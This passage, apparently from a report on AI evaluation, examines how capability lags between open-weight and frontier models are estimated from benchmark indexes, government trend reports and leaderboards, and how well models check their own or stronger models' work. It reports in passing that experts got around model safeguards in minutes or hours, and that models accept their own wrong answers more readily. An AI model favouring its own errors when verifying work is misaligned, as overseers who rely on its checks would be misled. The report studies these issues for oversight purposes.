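Most models have never been tested on most benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can still compare two models with no benchmark in common if a third model shares a benchmark with each of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model scores 20% on an easy test and a middling model scores 80% on it. The middling model also takes a hard test and scores 20%, and a new model scores 50% on the hard test. If the two tests have the same slope:

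1. On the easy test, the middling model's odds are 4 and the old model's are 1/4, so the middling model is ahead by a factor of 16.
2. On the hard test, the new model's odds are 1 and the middling model's are 1/4, so the new model is ahead by a factor of 4.
3. The new model is therefore ahead of the old one by a factor of 16 × 4 = 64.

The old model never took the hard test, but its odds there should be 1/64, which is a score of about 1.5%. Estimates like this let an index continue after its early benchmarks saturate.

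If the slopes may differ, the new test has two unknowns, its difficulty and its slope, so at least two models with different abilities must take both tests. In practice many more are needed, because every score contains some noise.

The noise matters most near the top and bottom of a test. A rise from 50% to 51% increases the odds by 4%, while a rise from 98% to 99% doubles them. A lucky guess on a saturated benchmark could therefore greatly change a model's position on the scale. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, though it then also uses that model's scores outside this range. The current version of the index also assumes that random variation shrinks as expected scores approach 0% or 100%.

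New benchmarks have the opposite problem. When almost every model scores close to zero, it is hard to estimate how much better a model would have to be to score 50%. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks for this reason. A generator–evaluator series would have the same problem with its hardest tasks, which have the least data and interest readers most.

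### How the hub feeds the index

The index draws on Epoch AI's benchmarking hub, a public database of results. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. (Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41, presumably from an earlier fit.) The scores come from three places:

- **Epoch AI's own runs**, for 13 benchmarks. These include SWE-bench Verified, the science test GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems.
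- **Outside leaderboards**, for 32 benchmarks. One of them is METR's time horizon, so the index and METR's graph are not independent evidence about the pace of AI progress.
- **Developers' reports**, for 14 benchmarks. Most are older tests, such as WinoGrande, which Epoch AI added to cover weaker models.

When Epoch AI runs a benchmark itself, it uses the same documented settings for every model and repeats most tests, typically 16 times for GPQA Diamond. It also publishes most of the transcripts, so outsiders can check how it scored each answer. Its scores can differ a good deal from developers' figures. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's average was 55%, give or take three points. Epoch AI attributes such differences to the settings but often can't identify which ones, because developers don't always publish their prompts.

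Developers can also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges this and argues that its own runs and independent leaderboards reduce the bias, since those results are published whether or not the model does well. This is a good answer to selective reporting, but as Epoch AI also concedes, it does not help if a developer has trained a model specifically to do well on the public tests.

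Epoch AI adjusts some scores for guessing before fitting the model. Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options scores 25% on average, so Epoch AI rescales the results to put that score at zero. Evaluators' scores would need the same adjustment. A reviewer who approves or rejects work by tossing a coin is right half the time on average, so 80% accuracy would become (80 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 60%.

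Faulty questions need a similar correction at the top of the scale. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the questions in Tiers 1–3 and 40% of those in Tier 4. A perfect model should score only 57% on Tiers 1–3, so Epoch AI treats 57% as the maximum. A raw score of 40% becomes 40/57, or about 70%. If a model has taken both versions of the test, only its score on the corrected version counts.

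Without this correction, the scale would underrate the strongest models most, and their lead over weaker models would look smaller than it was. A ceiling of 57% barely affects a weak model that solves 5% of the questions, but it makes a model near the ceiling look mediocre. A lag series would also need somebody to keep auditing its answer key, since even a prominent benchmark written by experts had an error rate of 43%.

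Epoch AI scores a model using its best result on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, which gives some advantage to models that testers have run in more configurations. It also fits all models and benchmarks together, so new data can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. A lag published in May could therefore change if recalculated in December, even for the same models and dates.

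### Working out a lag for Kimi K2.6

To find a lag, take the follower's score and look for the date when the leading group first reached it. The lag is the time between that date and the follower's release. Epoch AI published a table of scores with its May 2026 estimate that makes this easy to try. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the highest score among open-weight models. These are its score and those of some closed models that set records:

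| Model | Release date | Score | Published interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.13 | 144.61–155.84 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 146.38–157.62 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 | 146.92–157.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 150.79–161.36 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 | 155.08–165.39 |
| **Kimi K2.6 (open-weight)** | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 | 148.44–159.28 |
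| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 | 155.79–167.47 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to reach 151.60, on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days later, so its lag was five months.

Even without any uncertainty in the scores, the lag depends on how one reads the table. Closed models improve in steps, and Kimi K2.6 scores between two of them. Measured from GPT-5 Pro, the record-setting model it had caught up with, the lag is 6.4 months. Neither reading is wrong, but a publisher has to choose one and use it consistently.

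At the low end of Kimi K2.6's interval, 148.44, the first closed model to match it is GPT-5, and the lag grows to 8.4 months. At the high end, 159.28, no closed model had matched it by its release date, and Kimi K2.6 would have led for three days until GPT-5.5 Pro matched it. The central estimate is a lag of five months, but the interval seems to run from more than eight months behind to slightly ahead.

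That range is much too wide, because it varies only Kimi K2.6's score, while many of the errors are shared across models. Epoch AI computed these intervals by drawing random samples of the benchmark results and refitting the index each time. If a sample omits some informative results, the whole upper part of the scale can stretch, and every strong model's score rises together. The intervals in the table suggest that this happened often, since they all extend about 8 points above the central score and only about 3 below.

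If the errors were entirely shared, all the models' scores would rise or fall together. With every model in the table at the top of its interval, Kimi K2.6 has 159.28, GPT-5 Pro has 157.69 and Gemini 3 Pro has 161.36. With every model at the bottom, they have 148.44, 146.92 and 150.79. In both cases, Gemini 3 Pro is the first to match Kimi K2.6, and the lag is five months. The real uncertainty lies somewhere between this result and the eight-month range, but exactly where can't be determined from the published intervals. That requires comparing the two models within each refit, so a publisher should release the refits or calculate an interval for the lag itself.

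Epoch AI's current index uses a different statistical approach and fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every fit. Those two models therefore have no interval, and the intervals of the others describe their position relative to those two. This removes some of the shared error, but finding the interval for a lag between two other models still requires comparing them directly.

### Why the headline figure is four months

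Epoch AI compares models within each refit. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the refits. The lag averaged four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher than the leading model's, the average rose to six months.

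The 5% rule finds the shortest lag that the data don't rule out, so the four-month estimate is closer to a lower limit than to a best guess. Noisier data also give a shorter lag, because an open-weight model with a very uncertain score will beat more of its rivals in at least 5% of refits. This would be a serious fault in a generator–evaluator series, because a publisher that tested its evaluators on too few tasks would report that they were keeping up well.

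The score gap suggests that six months is the better estimate. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11, and compared it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The best closed score rose from 150.00 in August 2025 to 159.35 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, an 8-point gain takes a little over seven months.

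Averaging over days also matters because a follower's lag grows by a day every day until a better follower comes out. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on its release date, but by 28 May the index still had no better open-weight model, and the open-weight lag had grown to 6.3 months. An estimate made on release day measures the lag at its smallest. The daily average is more useful to policymakers who want to know how far behind a group of models usually is.

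### The published lags

Estimates from other organisations range from about two to eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) tested an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the same model's hacking abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its work on the subject, lists an October 2026 estimate based on a cybersecurity version of its index.

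| Estimate | Follower | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight model, average since January 2023 | Whole index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model, average since January 2026 | Whole index | 4 months, or 6 on central scores |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's data, as read by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
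| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

CAISI reports its GLM-5.2 results by naming the American models with similar capabilities, GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 for cyber. It does not give a lag in months, so the months in the table come from those models' release dates.

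### Which choices produce the differences

The choice of tests has the largest effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro is either two months behind or eight, depending on whose benchmarks one uses. CAISI's results show how this can happen. The following scores compare the model with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, about two and a half months earlier:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
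|---|---|---|
| Three maths competitions | 96–97% | 92–95% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (coding) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% |

The models are about equal on the first four rows, but DeepSeek is far behind on the last three. Someone who used only the first four tests would conclude that it was two or three months behind. The maths tests are so close to saturation that they can hardly separate the models. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are also not public, and private tests often show larger lags.

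CAISI's estimate is the more credible of the two because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. But the eight-month lag depends on how it weighted them. Abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek did badly, counts as much as all of maths, where it did well. CAISI left abstract reasoning out of its July report on GLM-5.2. The fall in the estimated lag from eight months to six may show that Chinese models were catching up, but part of it could come from the change in tests.

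Z.ai also rated GLM-5.2 more favourably than CAISI did. The company placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, and Opus 4.7 had come out only two months before. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The lag also depends on what the tests cover, and in a particular field it can be months longer or shorter than the overall figure. According to the same CAISI report, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but about four behind in cyber. Ho and colleagues found similar specialisation. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than a single capability score would predict and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did the reverse.

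CAISI and AISI both matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on cyber, despite using different tasks and methods. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and looked for the closed model with a comparable success rate, rather than fitting a common scale. This agreement is the best evidence that a lag in months can measure a real difference between models, and not just the tester's choice of tasks and methods.

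AISI's longer tests produced a different result. One simulates an attack on a corporate network that has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and it can't tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of what it was doing in a long task. The distinction would be just as important for an evaluator series, since a reviewer who can check a function may be unable to check a whole system.

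Epoch AI's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag for cyber is longer than the four months that CAISI and AISI found on short tasks, but it concerns a later model, GLM-5.3, and a later period. In April 2026, AISI had observed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever measured, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its own result did not predict how quickly open-weight models would match them. If open-weight models were slow to catch up, we would expect a longer lag by October, although different benchmarks could also explain it.

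Small test sets add uncertainty. In a preliminary estimate for Kimi K3, another open-weight model, CAISI relied on a single cyber benchmark with 41 tasks and warned that the confidence interval was wider than for other models.

The way testers run the models can also change the measured lag. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the maths tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. Even a drop from 97% to 90% cuts the odds of success by a factor of 3.6, or about 220 points on CAISI's scale for those tests. CAISI also had access to versions of the American models with some safeguards turned off, so that refusals didn't count as failures. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are.

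The choice between the best open-weight model and the best Chinese model as the follower has mattered less. In Epoch AI's May table, Kimi K2.6 was both the best Chinese model with a score and the best open-weight model.

None of these estimates covers unreleased closed models, and Epoch AI points out that its lag could be too short for this reason. A generator–evaluator series would also miss unreleased generators and evaluators, since a company may have a stronger generator than any it has released and a stronger evaluator checking it.

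### Points of unknown size

Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also says the absolute numbers mean nothing on their own. The claim that the scale is linear is hard to defend, because no capability scale has units of known size.

The spacing of points on a capability index depends on the logistic curve that relates capability to benchmark scores. On this curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark and a later rise from 73% to 88% are equal gains in capability. The test results don't require this, since a different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and make one gain larger. The calculation also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its difficulty and slope.

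CAISI's points are better defined, since a 400-point increase always means a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. But the points measure only success on tests. GPT-5.5's odds were 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's, which does not mean it was 14 times as good a programmer.

The points are easier to understand when they are related to something outside the index. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, and Epoch AI says that 5 points on its index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. This doesn't show that the steps on the scale are equal, because equal multiples of human time are not equally hard for an AI, as the refit of METR's data showed.

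The objection undermines any claim about the size of a gap. If open-weight models were 7 points behind in 2025 and 8 points behind in 2026, they may not have fallen further behind. The objection also undermines claims that progress has sped up or slowed down, if they rest on the slope of the index alone.

A lag in months avoids much of this because it depends only on the order of the scores, which is also why stretching the time-horizon scale doesn't change it. Squaring every score in Epoch AI's table would change the gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro from 6 points to about 1,900. But GPT-5 Pro would still be just below Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro would still be just above it, so the lag would still be five months. Epoch AI's 5% rule has the same advantage, since it only counts how often one model beats another.

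Some methods of finding a lag still depend on the size of the units. CAISI fits straight trend lines to each country's leading models, but a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another, so changing the scale would also change the horizontal distance between the lines. Ho and colleagues estimate how far apart the leading companies are by dividing a score gap by the yearly rate of progress, which works only if all points are equal in size. The seven-month estimate from Epoch AI's 8-point gap relies on the same assumption, so it can support the six-month figure but can't replace it.

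The choice of units has little effect on the order when every model takes every test, but when results are missing and two models have no test in common, it can decide which one is ahead. Suppose model A scores 80% on one test and model C scores 70% on another. The only link between them is model B, which scores 50% on A's test and 40% on C's. Both A and C beat B by 30 percentage points. In odds, A leads B by a factor of 4 and C leads B by a factor of 3.5, so A appears stronger. But if C's test has half the slope of A's, C's factor of 3.5 is equivalent to 3.5², or about 12, on A's test, and C appears stronger. The ranking, and therefore the lag, depends on an estimated slope. The best protection is to have the leaders and followers take as many of the same tests as possible.

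A lag in months also depends on the choice of tests. Squaring the scores doesn't change the order of the models, but replacing ARC-AGI-2 with another maths competition might. The two-month and eight-month estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ because the benchmarks rank the models differently, and a lag in months doesn't show which ranking is right.

The same lag in months can also represent different gaps in capability. Leaders can pull further ahead of followers in four months of rapid progress than in eight months of slow progress.

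Measuring the lag between generators and evaluators raises a further problem that lags between models don't have. An open-weight model and a closed model take the same test, so one difficulty per task is enough. Writing a proof and checking it are different tests, each with its own difficulty. Fitting the formula to both kinds of results would give one scale for producing work and another for judging it, and there would be no reason to expect 150 on the first to correspond to 150 on the second.

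A publisher could avoid comparing the two scales by comparing dates on the same tasks. It would group the tasks by how hard the work is to produce. For each group, it would record when a generator first succeeded at, say, half the tasks and when an evaluator first judged that kind of work with the required accuracy. The lag between those dates would still depend on the choice of tasks and the two thresholds, and the publisher would have to justify both.

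## Annual indexes, government trend reports and discontinued leaderboards

METR and CAISI run most of the tests behind the figures they publish, so they can give last year's model this year's test. The staff of an annual index mostly chart results that other people have published, so they have to wait for someone else to retest older models, and the series ends if nobody does.

The best-known compilation is the AI Index, which the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) publishes every year. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers some of the same topics but relies mainly on tests that its publisher, UK AISI, ran itself.

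### Where the AI Index gets its numbers

A steering committee of academic and industry experts leads the index, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025). In the 2024 and 2025 editions, the committee chose the year's most notable model releases, and the index's staff chose the benchmarks to represent each type of task.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) takes its scores from leaderboards, public repositories, and companies' own papers, blog posts and product releases, and it assumes that the companies' figures are accurate. Yet it also warns that developers' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, can differ by as much as five percentage points from those academic researchers obtain. A year later, the 15 best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, were all within about four points of each other, so an error of five points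 could have put any of them first.

A compiler also misses results that nobody has posted yet. In the 2025 edition, the top model on MMLU-Pro is China's DeepSeek-R1, with 84.0%. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the chart for the same test includes OpenAI's o1 at 89.3%, though o1 was released in December 2024, before DeepSeek-R1. The 2025 chart therefore put the frontier about five points too low and wrongly showed China ahead of the United States.

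### Half the benchmarks go each year

The chapter on technical performance has grown with every edition. These counts cover the benchmarks that have their own heading in the chapter's contents list:

| Edition | Benchmarks | Kept from the previous edition | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 21 | 3 | 18 |
| 2025 | 28 | 10 | 18 |
| 2026 | 33 | 14 | 19 |

About half of the 2024 benchmarks survived into 2025, and exactly half of the 2025 benchmarks survived into 2026. Of the 18 that were new in 2024, only five still have a heading two years later. (Some tests of factual accuracy may have moved to the chapter on responsible AI.)

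Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) explains that some benchmarks were dropped because they had saturated, some because they had no new record, and others because researchers had moved on to different problems. The staff listed 15 benchmarks dropped from the previous edition and noted no improvement since 2022 on 12 of them. That could mean saturation, stagnation, or that nobody had submitted a new score. People compiling an index often can't tell which, but an organisation with its own copy of the test can run a new model and find out.

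### Six headings, at most three lines

Six benchmarks have a heading in all three editions: MMLU, the Arena leaderboard, SWE-bench, MMMU, GPQA and PlanBench. Despite the shared headings, three of the six series are not continuous.

**MMLU.** The best score was 90.0% in the 2024 edition and 92.3% in 2025. The 2026 edition keeps the heading but charts only MMLU-Pro, where the best score is 91.2%. The switch made sense because the harder test separates models better. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. However, the 2026 score can't extend the earlier trend because it comes from a different test.

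**SWE-bench.** The first of the three best scores, 4.8%, is for the full set of 2,294 software problems, in a setting that told the model which files to change. The second, 71.7%, is OpenAI's result for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked. The third, 76.8%, is also for SWE-bench Verified, but every model used the same simple agent software. The switch to shared agent software may explain much of the apparent slowdown between 2025 and 2026.

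The 2026 PlanBench charts cover planning problems such as stacking blocks in order. They come from a single 2025 study of three language models and a conventional planning program, and they compare these systems at only one point in time.

The other three can be followed, with care. GPQA, the science test, has the cleanest series. Its best score rose by 48.9 points during 2024 and reached 93% in 2025, which is close to the test's ceiling. The 2026 chart uses data from Epoch AI's own runs, so the most dependable series in the compilation was measured by another organization.

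MMMU tests college-level questions that combine text with diagrams and tables. The best AI score rose from 59.4% at the end of 2023 to 78.2% in the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's index and 88.2% in the 2026 edition. However, Stanford HAI also changed the human benchmark, from 82.6% in the 2025 edition to the best human expert's score of 88.6% in the 2026 edition. The latest AI score is 5.6 points above the earlier benchmark but 0.4 points below the newer one.

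On the Arena, people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into Elo-style ratings, which it can later recalculate. The 2025 and 2026 editions therefore disagree about the same month, February 2025:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Best US model | 1,385 (Google) | 1,405 (OpenAI) |
| Best Chinese model | 1,362 (DeepSeek) | 1,400 (DeepSeek) |
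| US lead | 23 points, or 1.7% | 5 points, or 0.4% |

The 2026 figures come from a historical export with "style control", an adjustment for features such as length and formatting that can sway voters. This may explain some of the difference. For a long Arena series, it is better to take every point from the newest edition than to copy one from each.

The percentages in the last row don't mean much, because Stanford HAI divides the difference in points by the lower rating, and the zero on an Elo scale is as arbitrary as the one on Epoch AI's index. In March 2026 the best US model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, which Stanford HAI reports as 2.7%. If the Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, no vote would change, but the lead would fall to 1.6%. It would be clearer to say that a 39-point lead means people prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

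### The chart that compares AI with people

Each edition also has a summary chart that puts different benchmarks on one axis by showing each year's best score as a percentage of the human score. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, the best model scored 66.3% and people scored about 72.4%, so the chart places the model at about 92%.

Six lines appear in this chart in all three editions: ImageNet, VQA, SuperGLUE, SQuAD 2.0, MATH and MMLU. Most are old tests that models mastered long ago, and the 2024 edition lists ImageNet, VQA and SuperGLUE among its dropped benchmarks. Their lines are long because the scores no longer change. Only the recent lines still show progress.

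The scaling also makes the chart easy to misread. Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. These figures are almost certainly percentages of the human baseline rather than of problems solved, since the chapter's own SWE-bench chart shows the best model at 76.8% in February 2026.

The summary in the 2026 edition may misdescribe another figure. The chapter's highlights give error rates of up to 42% on widely used benchmarks, with the highest rate for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But the vertical axis of the chart behind this claim is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turn out to be faulty. If it has that meaning here, 42% of the questions that a detection method flagged were invalid, and the error rate for GSM8K as a whole could be far lower.

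Many people read the index only because of its short summaries, so it should keep them. Stanford HAI also links to its chart data, which lets outsiders check the arithmetic. But a misunderstanding about what a number measures would also appear in the spreadsheet, so a reader needs the original study or the individual test results to catch it.

A lag series would be at least as exposed to this problem. "Evaluators are 80% accurate" could refer to all the work they judged, the work they approved, or the errors they flagged, and the same evaluator can have a very different figure for each.

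### A year is a long time

The 2025 edition came out on 7 April 2025 with benchmark scores from no later than mid-February, which were more than a year old by the time the next edition replaced them. If METR's time horizons double every 131 days, they grow almost sevenfold in a year.

Some benchmarks go from hard to nearly solved between editions. The best score on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, rose from 20% in February 2025 to 77.3% in early 2026. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking tasks. It first got a heading in the technical performance chapter in 2026, when the best system already solved 93% of it, so a reader of the annual chapters would never have seen it as an open challenge.

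A lag of four to eight months, the range UK AISI gives for open models based on outside data, could appear and disappear between two yearly editions. But a yearly publication can include more frequent data. The Arena charts in the 2026 edition show how the leading models changed within each year, in enough detail to measure a lag of a few months after the fact. The lag can be measured from the date of each result, but the publication schedule determines how soon anyone learns about it. A policymaker who has to act within months would want more than one update a year.

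### What the UK's trends report disclosed

UK AISI published its trends report in December 2025, having tested frontier models since November 2023 and studied more than 30 of them. Most of the report's charts use step lines to show the best result so far, which is the form a lag calculation needs.

In the institute's tests, the success rate on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. On apprentice-level hacking tasks, it rose from under 9% to about 50%. Because the institute ran these tests itself, it could keep using the same task sets, including private ones that no public leaderboard covers.

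The institute disclosed a fair amount about its methods, including that it normally ran each task ten times per model and how it calculated the error bars. It also published its human experts' scores. The institute reported that the best models beat biology experts by up to 60% on open-ended questions. Since the experts scored 38%, the top model score must have been about 61%. Without the 38%, a reader couldn't tell whether the test was nearly saturated. The biology and chemistry lines also have different ceilings, because a perfect score would be 163% above the experts in biology but only 108% above them in chemistry, where the experts scored 48%.

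UK AISI omits the names of models and companies because, it says, it wants to illustrate trends, not compare developers. Anonymity may also make companies more willing to cooperate, since some give the institute access to models before release. The institute also withheld details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is easy to defend because a published test of dangerous biology skills could itself be dangerous.

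The missing model names are a bigger problem. Without them, outsiders can't match the institute's results with those of METR or Epoch AI, or check whether a jump came from one unusual model. For example, the report compares the safeguards of two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get around one model's safeguards and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get around the other's. This could show that safeguards improved quickly, or that one company takes them more seriously than another. The institute itself says that progress can look rapid or very limited depending on which systems one compares. Readers could judge for themselves if they knew the names. UK AISI named models in its later study of the hacking abilities of open-weight models, so it evidently doesn't consider anonymity essential in every case.

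### Measured series can drift too

Running the tests oneself is not enough to make the results comparable. Two details in the UK report would matter a great deal in a lag series.

Changes to the software around a model can raise its score. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for its hacking tests, and the same model's success rate on a development set rose by nearly ten percentage points. That gain would look like progress in AI unless the tester also reran some old models, as METR did when it changed its testing software.

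For some models released before 2025, UK AISI tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date. If the later version was better, the chart shows an ability arriving earlier than it did. UK AISI notes that this may lead it to underestimate the pace of improvement. In a series tracking how far evaluation lags behind generation, the same practice would make the lag look too long if applied to generators and too short if applied to evaluators. Recording the date of the exact version tested would avoid the problem.

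The institute also depends on AI evaluators. It uses an AI judge to score model-written laboratory instructions from 1 to 10, and it checked some of the instructions in a real laboratory. It describes validating automatic graders as a significant focus of its work. But while the report tracks generators over time, it doesn't track how good the graders are.

UK AISI called this its first public analysis of the trends and said it aims to publish regular editions, without giving a timetable. A later edition would be much more valuable if UK AISI repeated some of the same tasks and said which ones.

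### Two leaderboards that closed

Papers with Code was a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and gathered the papers' reported results into leaderboards. Meta, which owned it, closed it in July 2025 and redirected visitors to GitHub, apparently without a detailed public explanation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, launched a page of trending papers as a successor, but the page mainly helped people discover research and did not continue the old leaderboards. Copies of the database survive, largely because the site had offered it as a free download for years.

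Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index cited Papers with Code as the source for its charts of MMLU, HumanEval (a set of short programming problems) and LRS2 (a test of speech recognition and lip-reading). None of the three has its own chart in the 2026 chapter. The site's closure may not be the reason, since the best system had already scored 100% on HumanEval and the error rate on LRS2 was down to 1.3%. But anyone extending those charts would have had to find the new results themselves.

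Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ended for a different reason. It was a measured series, in which Hugging Face ran submitted open models through the same tests on its own computers. In June 2024 it started a new scale by replacing the original tests with harder ones, because many models were scoring near the top and some showed signs of contamination. It retired the leaderboard in March 2025, after testing more than 13,000 models. The team said the benchmarks were becoming obsolete as models' abilities changed, and that the ranking could encourage developers to improve in directions that no longer mattered. The results remain available as public datasets.

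Retiring a leaderboard for this reason is defensible, and probably better than leaving a misleading ranking online. The Hugging Face archive is more useful than the Papers with Code archive because its results come from a common set-up, so researchers can still compare the models in it or fit them to a new scale. The Papers with Code archive holds whatever each paper reported, under whatever conditions its authors chose. Neither archive will gain new results unless someone takes over the testing.

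The easiest way to protect a lag series is to deposit its results and testing code with an outside archive from the first release, while the people who understand them are still around. An index compiler can't do this for tests it doesn't run, and the AI Index now depends on a small number of testers. In the 2026 chapter, Stanford HAI gets data for eight of the 33 benchmarks from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, and for three more from Epoch AI. If those two organisations stopped publishing, a third of the benchmarks would lose their source.

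## What experiments show about evaluators and stronger generators

METR, Epoch AI and the annual indexes mostly track generators. The evidence on evaluators comes mainly from one-off experiments, each with its own tasks, models and definition of a correct judgment. Few cover more than one or two generations of models, so they show more about how evaluators fail than how fast evaluators are improving.

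### Models that check their own work

The usual way to test self-checking is to have a model answer a question several times and then choose its best answer. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of research on how AI systems should use computing power, recommends measuring the two steps separately. *Coverage* is the share of questions on which at least one answer is correct. *Conditional selection accuracy* is how often the model picks a correct answer when there is one. Multiplying the two gives the share of questions on which the model returns a correct answer.

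Jain ran this test on 86 problems from AIME, an American maths competition whose answers are whole numbers, so scoring them takes no judgment. GPT-5.4-mini answered each problem eight times. At least one answer was correct on 47 problems (54.7%), but the model selected a correct one on only 36 of those (41.9% of all 86), a conditional selection accuracy of 77%.

That figure overstates the model's ability to check its own answers, because a random pick would also succeed fairly often when several of the eight answers are correct. Jain reports that the model recovered 36% of the possible improvement, which implies it started at about 35%, presumably the accuracy of a single answer. Self-checking therefore raised the score from about 35% to 42%, while a perfect checker would have reached 55%.

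The other model, Gemini-3.5-flash, recovered 43%. Jain concludes that the gap widens as generators improve, because the stronger of the two models had the larger gap in percentage points. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and a gap in points can grow simply because a better generator produces more correct answers to choose from.

The method of selection also matters. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), a model compares candidate solutions two at a time on several separate aspects. With eight candidates per problem, this method beat both a reward model and choosing the most common answer in nearly every combination of model and subject. It also worked when the same model wrote and compared the solutions, and it helped most on the harder tests. On AIME, the most common answer was already a good choice. Some of Jain's gap may therefore come from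 how the models selected answers rather than from an inability to recognise correct ones. However, a method can outperform the alternatives and still leave many correct answers unselected.

Models also seem to be lenient towards their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from six models, including itself, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was overall and how easily each error fooled verifiers in general, a model still had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. Hiding who wrote an answer therefore doesn't make a self-check independent.

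According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training models to solve problems did not make them correspondingly better at checking solutions, even on the same task. Training them only to check solutions improved their problem-solving about as much as training them to solve problems did. Evaluators therefore won't automatically keep pace just because developers build them from the same models as the generators, but training aimed at evaluation seems to work.

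Checking is easier than generating when the task is to recall a simple fact. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a nonexistent disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. When later trained on unrelated material, they lost the ability to state the facts much faster than the ability to recognise them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern with old share prices and basketball scores.

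However, when Davidson and colleagues changed the facts, the models began to give the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers as correct. An evaluator like this would approve outdated work, and a test that used only current facts and obvious falsehoods would miss the problem.

### When another model does the checking

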